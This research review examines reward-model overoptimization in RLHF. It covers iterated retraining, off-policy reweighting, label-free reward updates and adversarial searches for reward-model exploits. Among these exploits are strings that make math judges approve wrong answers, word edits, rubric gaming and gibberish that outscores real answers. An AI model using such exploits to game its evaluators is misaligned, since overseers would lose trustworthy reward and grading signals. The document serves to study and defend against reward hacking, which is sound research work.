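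Replacing the latest batch with an equal sample spreads the same number of comparisons over more policies, and this helped slightly. Wolf and colleagues also tried a version of this sample in which each prompt appears exactly once. It was only modestly better, so repeated prompts were not a serious problem.

Pooling all four batches keeps the same mix of policies but uses four times as many comparisons. This helped more, and the advantage was already visible in round 2. One reason may be that a single batch has only 1,000 comparisons, while pooling reaches 2,000 in round 2. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold may not apply to other models, though, and Aouad and colleagues saw steady gains from 600 comparisons upward.

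Labels on responses from later policies prevent the collapse at a fixed budget of 1,000. Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of SFT responses, so we don't know how much of the collapse more SFT labels would have prevented.

### Combining reward models

Developers could also keep the old reward models and combine their scores, which avoids retraining on a growing dataset. The three-answer example shows why it might matter how they combine the scores. Suppose each reward model trains only on the newest batch, so it loses earlier corrections. The first model scores the good, padded and invented-citation answers 2, 4 and 3. The second, trained after the policy has started padding, scores them 2, 1 and 3. The third, trained after the policy has switched to invented citations, scores them 2, 4 and 0.

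| Reward function in round 3 | Good answer | Padded answer | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reward model | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest of all three | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the scores are averaged, the two models that overrate padding outweigh the one that learned not to. Taking the lowest score instead keeps every downward correction, so the good answer finally ranks first. It would also keep any score that was mistakenly low, which could steer the policy away from an excellent answer.

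In the simulation, averaging the scores or weights of the 70-million-parameter reward models did not clearly beat using the latest model alone, although all three options improved on round 1. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or the lowest score worked much better, and both came close to pooling the data by round 4. The lowest score had no clear advantage, although the example predicts one. Running several reward models at once also slows policy training and uses more memory.

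### When the policy cannot recover

The choice of starting policy had the largest effect. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy never recovered from overoptimization, whereas runs that restarted from the SFT policy, with preference data chosen the same way, improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses become less varied. PPO can reinforce only the responses the policy produces. If the policy gives a good answer only once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 256, the size they used, has about a 2.5 percent chance of containing it. Even if a corrected reward model would score that answer highly, PPO could rarely reinforce it.

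A good answer is hard to restore because training must first find it by sampling. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, the policy that maximizes the training objective multiplies the relative probability of an answer that scores one point higher by $e^{10{,}000}$, which would restore a good answer from almost any starting probability.

Research on other tasks supports this account. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common training algorithms reduce entropy. When the responses a policy already favors also earn more reward, reinforcing them concentrates the policy further. PPO strengthens the effect by updating several times on the same samples. Models trained with methods that maintain entropy were better able to learn in a new environment. Retraining the reward model similarly changes the policy's task.

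*Long-MDR* (2026) describes a similar stall in agents that do long research tasks. Once entropy dropped sharply, further updates brought little improvement and the agents kept repeating a narrow set of behaviors. The remedy was to return to the last checkpoint before the drop and resume training with a lower learning rate and a stronger incentive for variety.

Low entropy may not be the only cause. Networks in reinforcement learning often become less able to adapt as training continues, even when they receive useful new data. *AltNet* (2025) calls this plasticity loss and notes that its precise cause is unknown, but resetting the network is a common remedy. Restarting from the SFT policy would fix both problems, so its success doesn't show whether the cause was low entropy, plasticity loss or both.

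The comparison also doesn't prove that the fault was entirely in the policy. A damaged policy generates the responses for the next batch of preference comparisons, so its reward model may learn from a narrower and worse set of examples. Swapping the reward models would separate the two effects, but Wolf and colleagues don't report doing this. Researchers could train a fresh SFT policy against the reward model from a continued run, and continue training the damaged policy against the reward model from a restarted run. If the fresh policy did well and the damaged one still failed, the fault would be in the policy.

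Comparing continued and restarted runs at equal KL divergence doesn't settle the question either, because a continued policy starts the round far from the SFT policy, and part of that distance may be unrelated to the current reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting its score or its gold reward.

Interpolation gave intermediate results. Average gold reward improved steadily, particularly with the larger reward model, but seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover. Wolf and colleagues think interpolation might match or overtake restarts after more rounds, because restarting discards useful progress along with the overoptimization.

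Wolf and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2022 pipeline restarted from its initial policy in each round. The reward model's inflated scores for Anthropic's final policies therefore did not come from damage carried over from earlier rounds.

### What the remaining error can be

The gold model supplied the labels, so labeler error cannot explain the overoptimization that remained after round 4. The remaining possible causes are limited capacity, limited data and renewed distribution shift within the round.

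The simulation limits the reward models' capacity by design, using a gold model 100 times larger than the smaller reward models. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers choose a much larger gold model to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a finite network to capture. The 160-million-parameter reward models consistently led to higher gold reward than the 70-million-parameter ones, as we would expect if the smaller models could not represent the right scores.

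But a larger reward model may also learn more from the same comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that larger models generally improved faster as data grew. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If so, more labels could give the smaller model much of the larger one's advantage, and that advantage would not show that the smaller model has errors more data cannot fix.

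The data was certainly limited. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gold reward that any policy can gain over its starting point from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ nats:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, and $p$ is the share of all labeled and unlabeled responses that could answer a given prompt. Even when $p$ is 1, its maximum, the logarithm is about 7.6 for 1,000 comparisons and 9.0 for 4,000. In this model, moving beyond 9 nats cannot raise the limit further, but the policies in the simulation moved hundreds of nats.

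These numbers are too pessimistic for real reward models, because the bound assumes that a label on one response reveals nothing about similar responses. PPO also uses far more KL divergence than an efficient optimizer would for the same gain. Still, the mismatch is so large that we should expect some error from lack of data. Extra rounds also only added responses to the same 1,000 instructions, while the policy trained on different instructions, so some of the remaining error may come from instructions that the comparisons never covered.

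The rise in MMD suggests that renewed shift is the explanation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that even unlimited labels on samples from the starting policy may not lead to an optimal policy, because training keeps changing the policy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how quickly information about the current policy goes out of date. They made controlled changes to the reward model and used samples from six partly trained policies to forecast how each change would affect the gap between the reward model's score and a gold reward. The forecast order of the changes closely matched the actual order over the first 30 training steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but the actual order had reversed by step 200. In exploratory analyses, the reversal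 was associated with how much further the policy had moved.

This supports the idea that a correction can lose its effect within a single round. That doesn't always happen, because the order of three realistic upgrades to the reward model stayed the same through step 200. Wang and colleagues cite the four-round simulation as evidence that overoptimization persists under iterated RLHF. It did persist, but it also became much weaker.

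Regressional error may account for some of the remaining gap as well, since Gao and colleagues expected iteration to leave it in place.

A follow-up experiment could distinguish the main causes by labeling many responses from several points in round 4 and retraining the same small reward model on them. If the reward model still misjudged held-out responses from those points, the likely problem would be its limited capacity. If it judged them well but failed again after the policy trained further, the cause would be that the policy's outputs had shifted again. If it judged them well and remained accurate as the policy trained further, that would suggest the original runs had too few labels.

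### Small models and simulated labels

All the models in the simulation were much smaller than those in commercial assistants. Wolf and colleagues justify the small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimization curve. But that finding comes from only two policies in a single round, so it does not show how a more capable policy would behave against a reward model that keeps changing. A stronger policy might exploit the reward model in ways that a 410-million-parameter model cannot.

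Four rounds are also too few to show whether errors would keep shrinking after an initial decline. By comparison, Meta collected 14 batches for Llama 2 and made 15 versions of its character models.

Simulated labels are also more consistent than human ones. Human annotators agree only about 60 to 75 percent of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. If two annotators each made independent random mistakes on a quarter of the pairs, they would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Those mistakes would halve the signal, so a team would need roughly four times as many labels for the same precision. With human labels, batches of 1,000 would probably have brought smaller improvements.

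Finally, the gold reward is true only because the researchers treat it as true. At a divergence of hundreds of nats, the policy's responses are probably unlike those the AlpacaFarm reward model was trained on, so the gold scores may be wrong there. If the gold model overrates a strange kind of response, retraining makes the smaller reward model overrate it too, and this counts as an improvement in the simulation.

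## Correcting the reward model for the shift without new labels

In the four-round simulation, retraining changed both the responses the reward model learned from and their labels. A sharper test keeps the old responses and labels and changes only how much each pair counts in training. If the reward model improves when pairs that resemble the current policy's output count for more, the improvement cannot come from new labels, new prompts, or more careful labelers. A failure would be less informative, because even if distribution shift causes the errors, reweighting cannot correct them when the old data contains nothing like the current responses.

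Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama developed a way to correct the reward model for the shift without new labels in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Off-policy learning uses data that a different policy produced.

### Covariate shift and a reward model that is too simple

Ackermann and colleagues explain overoptimization as covariate shift in a misspecified reward model. Covariate shift means that a model's inputs change after training while the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same. In RLHF, the inputs are pairs of responses and the rule is the labelers' judgment. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* also compares overoptimization to covariate shift.

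With unlimited labels, covariate shift harms a reward model only if the model is misspecified, because its best fit then depends on which responses are most common in the data. More labels on the first policy's responses move such a model closer to the best fit for those responses, which is the wrong fit for later policies' responses.

Fitting a straight line to a curve shows the effect. Suppose the true reward of a response depends only on its length $x$, in hundreds of words, and equals $4x - x^2$. The reward rises from 0 to 4 at 200 words, then falls back to 0 at 400. The reward model can only be a straight line, and training picks the line with the smallest average squared error on responses spread evenly over a range of lengths.

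| Lengths in the data | Best line | Score at 100 words (true reward 3) | Score at 300 words (true reward 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 words | $0.67 + 2x$ | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| 200 to 400 words | $8.67 - 2x$ | 6.67 | 2.67 |
| 0 to 400 words | $2.67$ | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The first two lines each rank all responses in their own range correctly. But a policy trained against the first line will write longer and longer responses, and their true reward falls once they pass 200 words.

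This error has two causes, and removing either would remove it. The first is distribution shift, since labels on responses of 200 to 400 words would correct the error in that range. The second is limited capacity, since a reward model that could represent a curve would have learned the right one from accurate labels on the short responses alone.

In the third line, pooling gives every length the same score, which is a drawback. In the four-round simulation, though, pooling all the batches worked better than using only the latest one, which suggests that a shortage of data mattered more there than this kind of misfit.

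Even a straight line can be a useful reward model if it is refit often. If the data covers lengths within 100 words of an average of $m$ hundred words, the best-fitting line has a slope of $4 - 2m$, so it favors longer responses when the average is below 200 words and shorter ones when it is above. A policy that moves only a little after each fit therefore settles at 200 words, the best length.

### How the weights work

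Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the labeled responses and $\pi_i$ the current policy. The correction multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

This importance weight is the product of two ratios, one for each response. Each ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the first policy. The labeler's choice does not affect the weight, because the labeler judges a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on labeled pairs from the current policy.

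Suppose the first policy padded 1 percent of its answers and the current policy pads half of them. Padded answers are then 50 times as common as before, and plain ones about half as common. Each old pair is weighted by the product of these ratios for its two answers. Among 1,000 old pairs, about 980 contain two plain answers and get a weight of 0.26 each, while about 20 contain one answer of each kind and get 25 each. Those 20 pairs make up two thirds of the total weight, so a few odd judgments among them could distort the reward model.

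Policy training shifts the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this shift as an exponential tilt of the starting policy. Reweighting the existing labeled data to match the shift therefore gives more weight to high-scoring responses, where overrating matters most.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how much less accurately the reweighted reward model predicts labels on the current policy's pairs than the best model of its kind. The bound shrinks to zero as the number of old pairs grows, but it is proportional to the largest possible weight. Part of it falls only with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest weight is ten times as large, keeping that part the same takes a hundred times as many pairs. They acknowledge that predicting labels accurately on the current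 policy's pairs does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

In principle, the preference pairs should be reweighted and the reward model retrained after every policy update. That would take too much compute, so this happens only after every 100,000 training samples. The pairs stay the same apart from their weights, and the policy continues from where it was. At each retraining, the KL penalty is also changed to measure distance from the current policy instead of the SFT policy, and PPO's value function, which estimates the expected reward, is reset.

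To limit variance, they raise the weights to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which flattens them. The correction is complete at $\eta = 1$, and all pairs count equally at $\eta = 0$. They used $\eta = 0.001$ in most language experiments, which reintroduces bias and means the bound no longer applies.

### Results on summaries and chat

The first experiment was a toy problem in which the policy chose a point in a square and received a reward from a hilly surface. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too few to represent the surface. Standard training stagnated, while training with unflattened weights came close to the best possible reward in three stages. The first policy's choices covered most of the square, so the old data included the regions that later policies visited.

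In the language experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. It labeled 278,496 pairs of SFT responses for TL;DR summarization. For chat, the team used the AlpacaFarm data with long examples removed. The table shows each policy's win rate, in percent, against the datasets' reference responses, as judged by the gold model. One correction means retraining the reward model once on reweighted pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model, and weighted preference optimization (WPO) also weights the pairs based on the current policy's probabilities.

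| Task and policy | SFT | DPO | WPO | PPO | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 2.2 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
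| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row gives the mean and standard deviation of three seeds, and each of the remaining rows comes from one seed. The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a related algorithm, instead of PPO. In summarization, two corrections beat PPO by 9 to 28 points. The gains in chat were 3 to 4 points, too small to establish with a single seed.

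The summarization gain also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeler and judge. The win rate rose from 57.0 percent with PPO to 62.9 percent with one correction and 70.4 percent with two. In another single-seed run, the third and fourth corrections raised the win rate from 71.7 percent to 74.4 percent and then to 74.9 percent.

### Did the weights cause the improvement?

The language experiments changed other things besides the weights. In a single-seed comparison, PPO had a win rate of 59.6 percent, and resetting the value function brought it to 60.0 percent. Keeping the first reward model but measuring the KL penalty from the newer policy raised it to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with one correction and 71.7 percent with two. Most of the gain from one correction could therefore be achieved without changing the reward model.

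This also means that the first reward model was still useful further from the SFT policy, and that the penalty had been limiting the standard run. Just weakening the penalty in PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

The flattened weights were also nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.001 and capped each raw weight at 10, so no pair could have a flattened weight above $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. In the padding example, pairs with one padded answer would get a weight of 1.002 and pairs of plain answers 0.999. Even a pair that had become $e^{40}$ times less likely would keep a weight of 0.96.

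If the weights caused the improvement, strengthening them might change the win rate consistently. Without the cap, the win rates were 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent for $\eta$ values of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4 percent for PPO. The win rates show no trend as $\eta$ increases, although greater variance could have offset the benefit of less bias.

Retraining the reward model after every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining it more often, even though frequent retraining should help if the reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. The team suspects that PPO's value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset, which would make frequent retraining perform worse for a reason unrelated to the reward model.

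The experiments lack a control that retrains the reward model with equal weights and keeps everything else the same. A second reward model trained on the same pairs may make different random errors, so retraining could stop the policy from exploiting the first model's errors even without any correction for the shift. Until someone runs this control, the toy problem is the better evidence for the covariate shift explanation. The language experiments instead support the conclusion that training in stages can get substantially more out of old labels. When a fresh-label pipeline outperforms a single standard run, the gains may therefore come at least partly from the stages rather than the labels.

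### Responses the first policy almost never gave

Reweighting needs old examples of the kinds of responses that the current policy gives. A language model assigns every response some probability, so the weight is always defined in theory, but the old data may contain no examples to apply it to. The 278,496 summary pairs contain about 557,000 responses, so a kind of response with a probability of one in ten million has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing among them. If it doesn't appear and the current policy gives it half the time, no choice of weights can make up for the missing judgments.

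*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) proposes a pessimistic reward model that gives low estimates to responses a baseline policy rarely produces. This can stop the policy from exploiting an overrated response without anyone labeling it, but it can also steer the policy away from an excellent response.

Reweighting also cannot correct systematic labeler errors of the kind that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes. If labelers preferred invented citations in a few old pairs, and the policy now invents citations often, reweighting gives those mistaken labels more influence.

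### New responses without new judgments

Other methods retrain the reward model on the current policy's responses without new labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) proposed two early versions in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce SAVE in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. Whether such a method can correct an error depends on what it uses in place of new labels.

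| Method | New information | What decides which response is better | Could it correct an error in the original labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning on policy, two views | What the policy's responses to one instruction have in common | The original labels | Only if the error rests on surface features that the method discards |
| Reward learning on policy, synthetic pairs | Which meaning the policy expresses most often | Mainly the policy's most common answer | Yes, where that answer is right and the labels were wrong |
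| R2M | The policy's hidden states, its internal representation of a response | The reward model's own scores | Only if the hidden states outweigh the old scores |
| SAVE | How current responses score relative to the average for their prompt | The reward model's own scores | Not if the reward model makes the error consistently |

Suppose that, in the three-answer example, the reward model scores invented citations at 3 and the good answer at 2, and the policy invents citations 90 percent of the time. All three methods would reinforce the error. The synthetic-pair method would usually mark the invented citations as preferred because they are the most common answer. R2M would do so because they have the highest score, and SAVE because their score is above the average of 2.9.

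To create synthetic pairs, Lang and colleagues sampled ten responses per instruction and grouped them by meaning. If the largest group contained at least half the responses, they paired its highest-scoring response with a random one from another group. These labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator only 59 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the old reward model's labels. The preferred responses were also longer, averaging 510 characters against 449.

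They retrained the policy from the SFT policy, and in a simulated test it won 50.2 percent of the time against an older OpenAI model, compared with 46.8 percent for PPO. With human training labels and human judges, the win rates were 57.4 and 55.1 percent. But pairs labeled by the old reward model alone gave 48.9 percent in the simulated test, so much of the gain over PPO there did not require information from the policy's most common answers. The PPO figures also came from earlier published runs. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than PPO in summarization, at 57.1 ± 9.7 percent against 62.9 ± 2.7, and had mixed results in chat.

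R2M feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model's scoring layer. After each policy update, it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as a preference pair and trains only the added layers and the scoring layer on these pairs. On TL;DR, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3 to 81.6 percent, but updating the scoring layer on such pairs without the hidden states lowered it from 75.3 to 66.9 percent. In a chat test with Llama 3, the win rate was 28.4 percent without R2M, 34.5 percent with it, and 25.4 percent when random noise replaced the hidden states. The hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information about quality.

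The R2M reward model's accuracy on held-out preference labels also rose, from 72.3 percent for the original to 77.4 or 78.6 percent, depending on the policy, so an update without new labels can correct some errors. However, the test used a fixed set of responses, so it did not measure whether the reward model became more accurate on the current policy's responses.

SAVE trains a second output of the reward model to predict the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. It raises the scores of responses above that average and lowers the scores of those below it, at first leaving out responses close to it. Two equally good answers can then both count as good, whereas the highest-versus-lowest rule would force the reward model to separate them. Wang and colleagues argue that policy training helps by finding responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Their proof assumes that the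 reward model's loss rises with its true error, but when the reward model supplies its own labels, a confident mistake can produce a low loss.

SAVE raised average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks from 76.0 percent to 76.7 with one policy and 77.3 with a stronger one. Further training on old preference data reached 76.4. In the most relevant control, SAVE kept training the reward model on new samples from a frozen policy, and accuracy reached 76.4 percent with the first policy and 76.5 with the stronger one. Updating the policy therefore added 0.3 and 0.8 points, but with the first policy, changing the learning rates alone moved the average by as much as 0.3.

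## Searching for new exploits after each retraining

A round of policy training in which the gold reward never falls is weak evidence that the reward model has no exploits left. The policy may never have produced a much worse response that would have scored just as well. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave a policy ordinary training for three times as many steps as gave the best results. On test prompts, only 1.3 percent of its responses scored above average with the reward model but near the bottom with the gold model. A separate model that they trained to find such responses succeeded on every prompt.

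Developers can therefore run the iterated loop with a search model in place of the ordinary policy. They train the search model to find responses that the reward model overrates, add those responses to the reward model's training data, retrain it, and search again. The share of attempts that succeed in each round shows how easy errors still are to find, even if no ordinary policy has encountered them yet.

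### How the search model learns

A high score alone doesn't show that a response is overrated, so the search needs a second opinion. Bukharin and colleagues take it from another reward model. If $r_1$ is the score from the reward model under test and $r_2$ the score from the other one, the search model earns

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

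The threshold $T(x)$ is the average $r_1$ of the SFT policy's responses to the prompt, and the constant $C$ ensures that any response below the threshold gets a lower reward than any response above it. So the search model looks for responses that the first reward model scores above average and the second scores very low.

The weight $\lambda$, which the team set between 8 and 12, keeps the search from selecting good responses just because one reward model scores them higher than the other. Suppose the two models score a good response at 3 and 1, and a bad one at 1 and −0.5. With $\lambda$ at 1, the good response gets 2 and the bad one 1.5. With $\lambda$ at 10, the good response gets −7 and the bad one 6. In an experiment with a synthetic gold reward, equal weights cut the search's success rate from 93 to 16 percent, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

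The team kept a response only if it passed the threshold and the weighted difference in scores was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for SFT responses. This filter relies on extreme disagreement indicating low quality. Disagreement between the two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold reward among the search model's responses, compared with −0.05 among ordinary SFT responses.

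The team paired each response that passed the filter with an SFT response that scored above average, and treated the SFT response as preferred. No person labeled these pairs. In each round, the team added about 1,000 of them to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch.

### Success before and after retraining

Bukharin and colleagues also searched three public reward models with top scores on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs. Here the search succeeded if the reward model scored the search model's response higher than an alternative but a judge preferred the alternative. The last column gives the success rate for an ordinary policy after too much training.

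| Reward model | Search, human judges | Search, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Search, Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from four annotators and 50 samples per method, so they have standard errors of up to about 6 points. The choice of judge matters much more for the 70-billion-parameter model, where the rate was 83 percent with human judges and 24 percent with Llama 405B. The team suspects that language model judges misjudge some of the same responses.

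Each reward model had a different weakness, and exploits for one seldom worked on another. The errors may be peculiar to each model, but the search also selected exploits that didn't work on the 70-billion-parameter model, because the team used that model as a check when searching the 27- and 340-billion-parameter models.

The team tested retraining on reward models with 8 billion parameters, not on these three models, and stopped after two rounds because the search no longer succeeded. The paper charts the decline in the search's success rate, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, but does not give the rate for each round.

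Policy training also stayed stable for longer. With real preference data, policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. They also kept improving for longer than policies trained against the average of several reward models, or against that average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In the synthetic experiment, retraining raised the highest reward only slightly, so its main benefit was to delay or prevent the later decline. Two rounds took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF.

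A comparison with the method RRM suggests that the choice of examples mattered. RRM teaches the reward model to reject random responses taken from other prompts. It was a strong alternative, but training was much more stable with the examples from the search. RRM at least doubled the size of the dataset, so the search's advantage probably didn't come from having more examples. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs from the search made the final policy worse. The team suspects that the pairs were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

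If a search finds no new exploits after two rounds, the reward model may have had a limited number of errors that new examples could correct. There may also be exploits left that this search method could not find.

### Searching hardened evaluators again

If the reward model's errors are off-distribution, researchers who search equally hard for exploits after each retraining should see their success rate fall toward zero. The rate should level off above zero if a shared blind spot keeps the same exploits working, or if adversarial dynamics keep producing new ones. To distinguish these two cases, researchers also need to record what the responses look like. More recent studies have found something like each of the three patterns, although they searched very different systems.

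The largest fall in the search's success rate, from 63.5 percent to 4.3 percent, comes from *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They composed harmful requests from a fixed list of topics, personas, goals and tactics, and looked for failures in a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. Before searching again, they fine-tuned the reward model on its failures and trained the policy against it. Many of the remaining cases were ambiguous requests where people could disagree about the right response, so they may not be exploits.

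However, the rate combines failures of the policy and the reward model, so a more cautious policy could account for much of the drop. The second search also used the same list as the first, and there may have been few new exploits left to find with it.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested whether exploits found on other models could still fool retrained evaluators. The evaluators were language models that decide whether a math answer is correct, and the exploits were short strings that made them approve wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned two evaluators on such strings, then searched for new ones, using each evaluator's own predictions to propose candidates. None of 50 candidates fooled the first evaluator, based on Llama, and none of 807 fooled the second, based on Qwen. But new strings found on other models still fooled the Llama-based evaluator 12.25 percent of the time.

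After the fine-tuning, the search found no genuine exploits for either evaluator. This means little for the Llama-based evaluator, because the same kind of search had found only 35 before the fine-tuning, each of which worked on a single prompt. The result is more impressive for the Qwen-based evaluator, since the original search had found strings that fooled it on every prompt.

The variety of training examples again mattered more than their number. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-based evaluator on ten strings chosen to cover nine kinds of exploit, strings from other model families fooled it 4 percent of the time. When they used 50 strings, with most of the additions coming from two kinds, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. A low exploit success rate after one retraining can therefore depend as much on the mix of examples as on how many errors remain.

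They also trained policies against the Qwen-based evaluator, ten times before fine-tuning it and ten times after. On one math dataset, five of the first ten runs collapsed into wrong answers that the evaluator approved, and none of the second ten did. Most of the wrong approvals in the first ten runs involved a kind of response missing from the fine-tuning examples, yet fine-tuning reduced them by 99 percent. Correcting some exploits can evidently remove others, which the strong form of adversarial dynamics would not predict. The team did not test repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

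In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited responses that people had rejected, trying to make a reward model score them above the preferred response. The success rate stayed high. The hardened reward model in the table had been trained on several kinds of manipulated text.

| Type of edit | Success, ordinary model | Success, hardened model | Average edits, ordinary → hardened |
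|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93% | 63% | 98 → 276 |
| Word swaps guided by the reward model's internals | 95% | 65% | 94 → 272 |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99% | 97% | 49 → 83 |

These searches were very thorough, with up to 512 steps and 256 candidates per step. A failed search counts as 512 edits in the averages. Tamber and colleagues show that a smaller search budget makes the same reward models look much more robust, so a success rate means little without the budget used. Training against one type of manipulation also protected poorly against some others. For example, training against word swaps did not reliably stop unrelated sentences from raising a score.

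The study hardened each reward model only once, so the high success rates don't establish a plateau, and further rounds might have lowered them. Hardening may still have helped. Policies trained against a hardened reward model won about 46 percent of comparisons with policies trained against an ordinary one and lost 39 to 43 percent. Ordinary policy training is a weaker search for exploits, so making them harder to find can help even if they still exist.

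*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most persistent exploits. Its reward is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model writes for each task. One model writes the most useless answer it can that still meets the criteria, and also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the useless answer does too well, the system revises the rubric and tries again. After the first repair during training, the search found a new exploit in 84 percent of cases (247 of 293).

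The new exploits were milder. Before training, revisions reduced the useless answer's average lead over the honest one from 0.43 to 0.01. But the system adopted a revision only if it reduced the lead in a new test, so part of this improvement comes from selecting favorable results. The criterion for a successful exploit is also lenient at this stage, because the useless answer wins unless the honest one leads by at least 0.20. The useless answer can therefore win with a lower score.

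New exploits were frequent, but their advantage shrank, a pattern between what adversarial dynamics and a limited stock of errors would each produce. Rubrics may also be unusually prone to new exploits, because a new criterion covers only what it states, while a reward model can generalize from a corrected example to similar responses. In a third of the exploits that the team classified, the answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized.

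All these results depend on what kinds of text the search covers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a search model to produce text that isn't recognizable language. Depending on the method, 97.6 or 100 percent of its outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers with a top-ranked reward model. Random text never did, so the reward model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar but makes specific errors that optimization had to find. This reward model had not been hardened against such a search, but the result shows how the success rate of a search restricted to ordinary language could fall to zero while many exploits remained outside its range.

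One safeguard is to reserve a stronger search for exploits until after the loop ends. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes up to ten rounds of finding and fixing exploits in the programs that check AI agents' work. A more capable model then attacks the revised programs, with and without hints from published exploits. The test also measures how many valid solutions still pass, because a program that rejects everything would have no exploits.

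### When the judge shares the error

A search that relies on a second reward model can miss an error both models share, as can Anthropic's check with two reward models. In the three-answer example, the reward model under test scores good answers at 2, padded ones at 4 and invented citations at 3. Suppose the second reward model scores them at 2, 1 and 3, the threshold is 2, and $\lambda$ is 10. Padding then earns the search model $4 - 10 = -6$, while invented citations earn $3 - 30 = -27$, so the search model learns to avoid invented citations even though both reward models score them above good answers.

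Once retraining has corrected the score for padding, only invented citations pass the threshold. But their weighted difference is −27, lower than the −18 of a good answer, so the filter discards them and the reward model's score for them is never corrected. An ordinary policy would still learn to invent citations.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate. The two reward models in their synthetic experiment differed only in the order of their training data, which makes shared errors likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can similarly settle on errors that neither exposes. It recommends anchoring the process in outside preferences or using strong adversarial competition.

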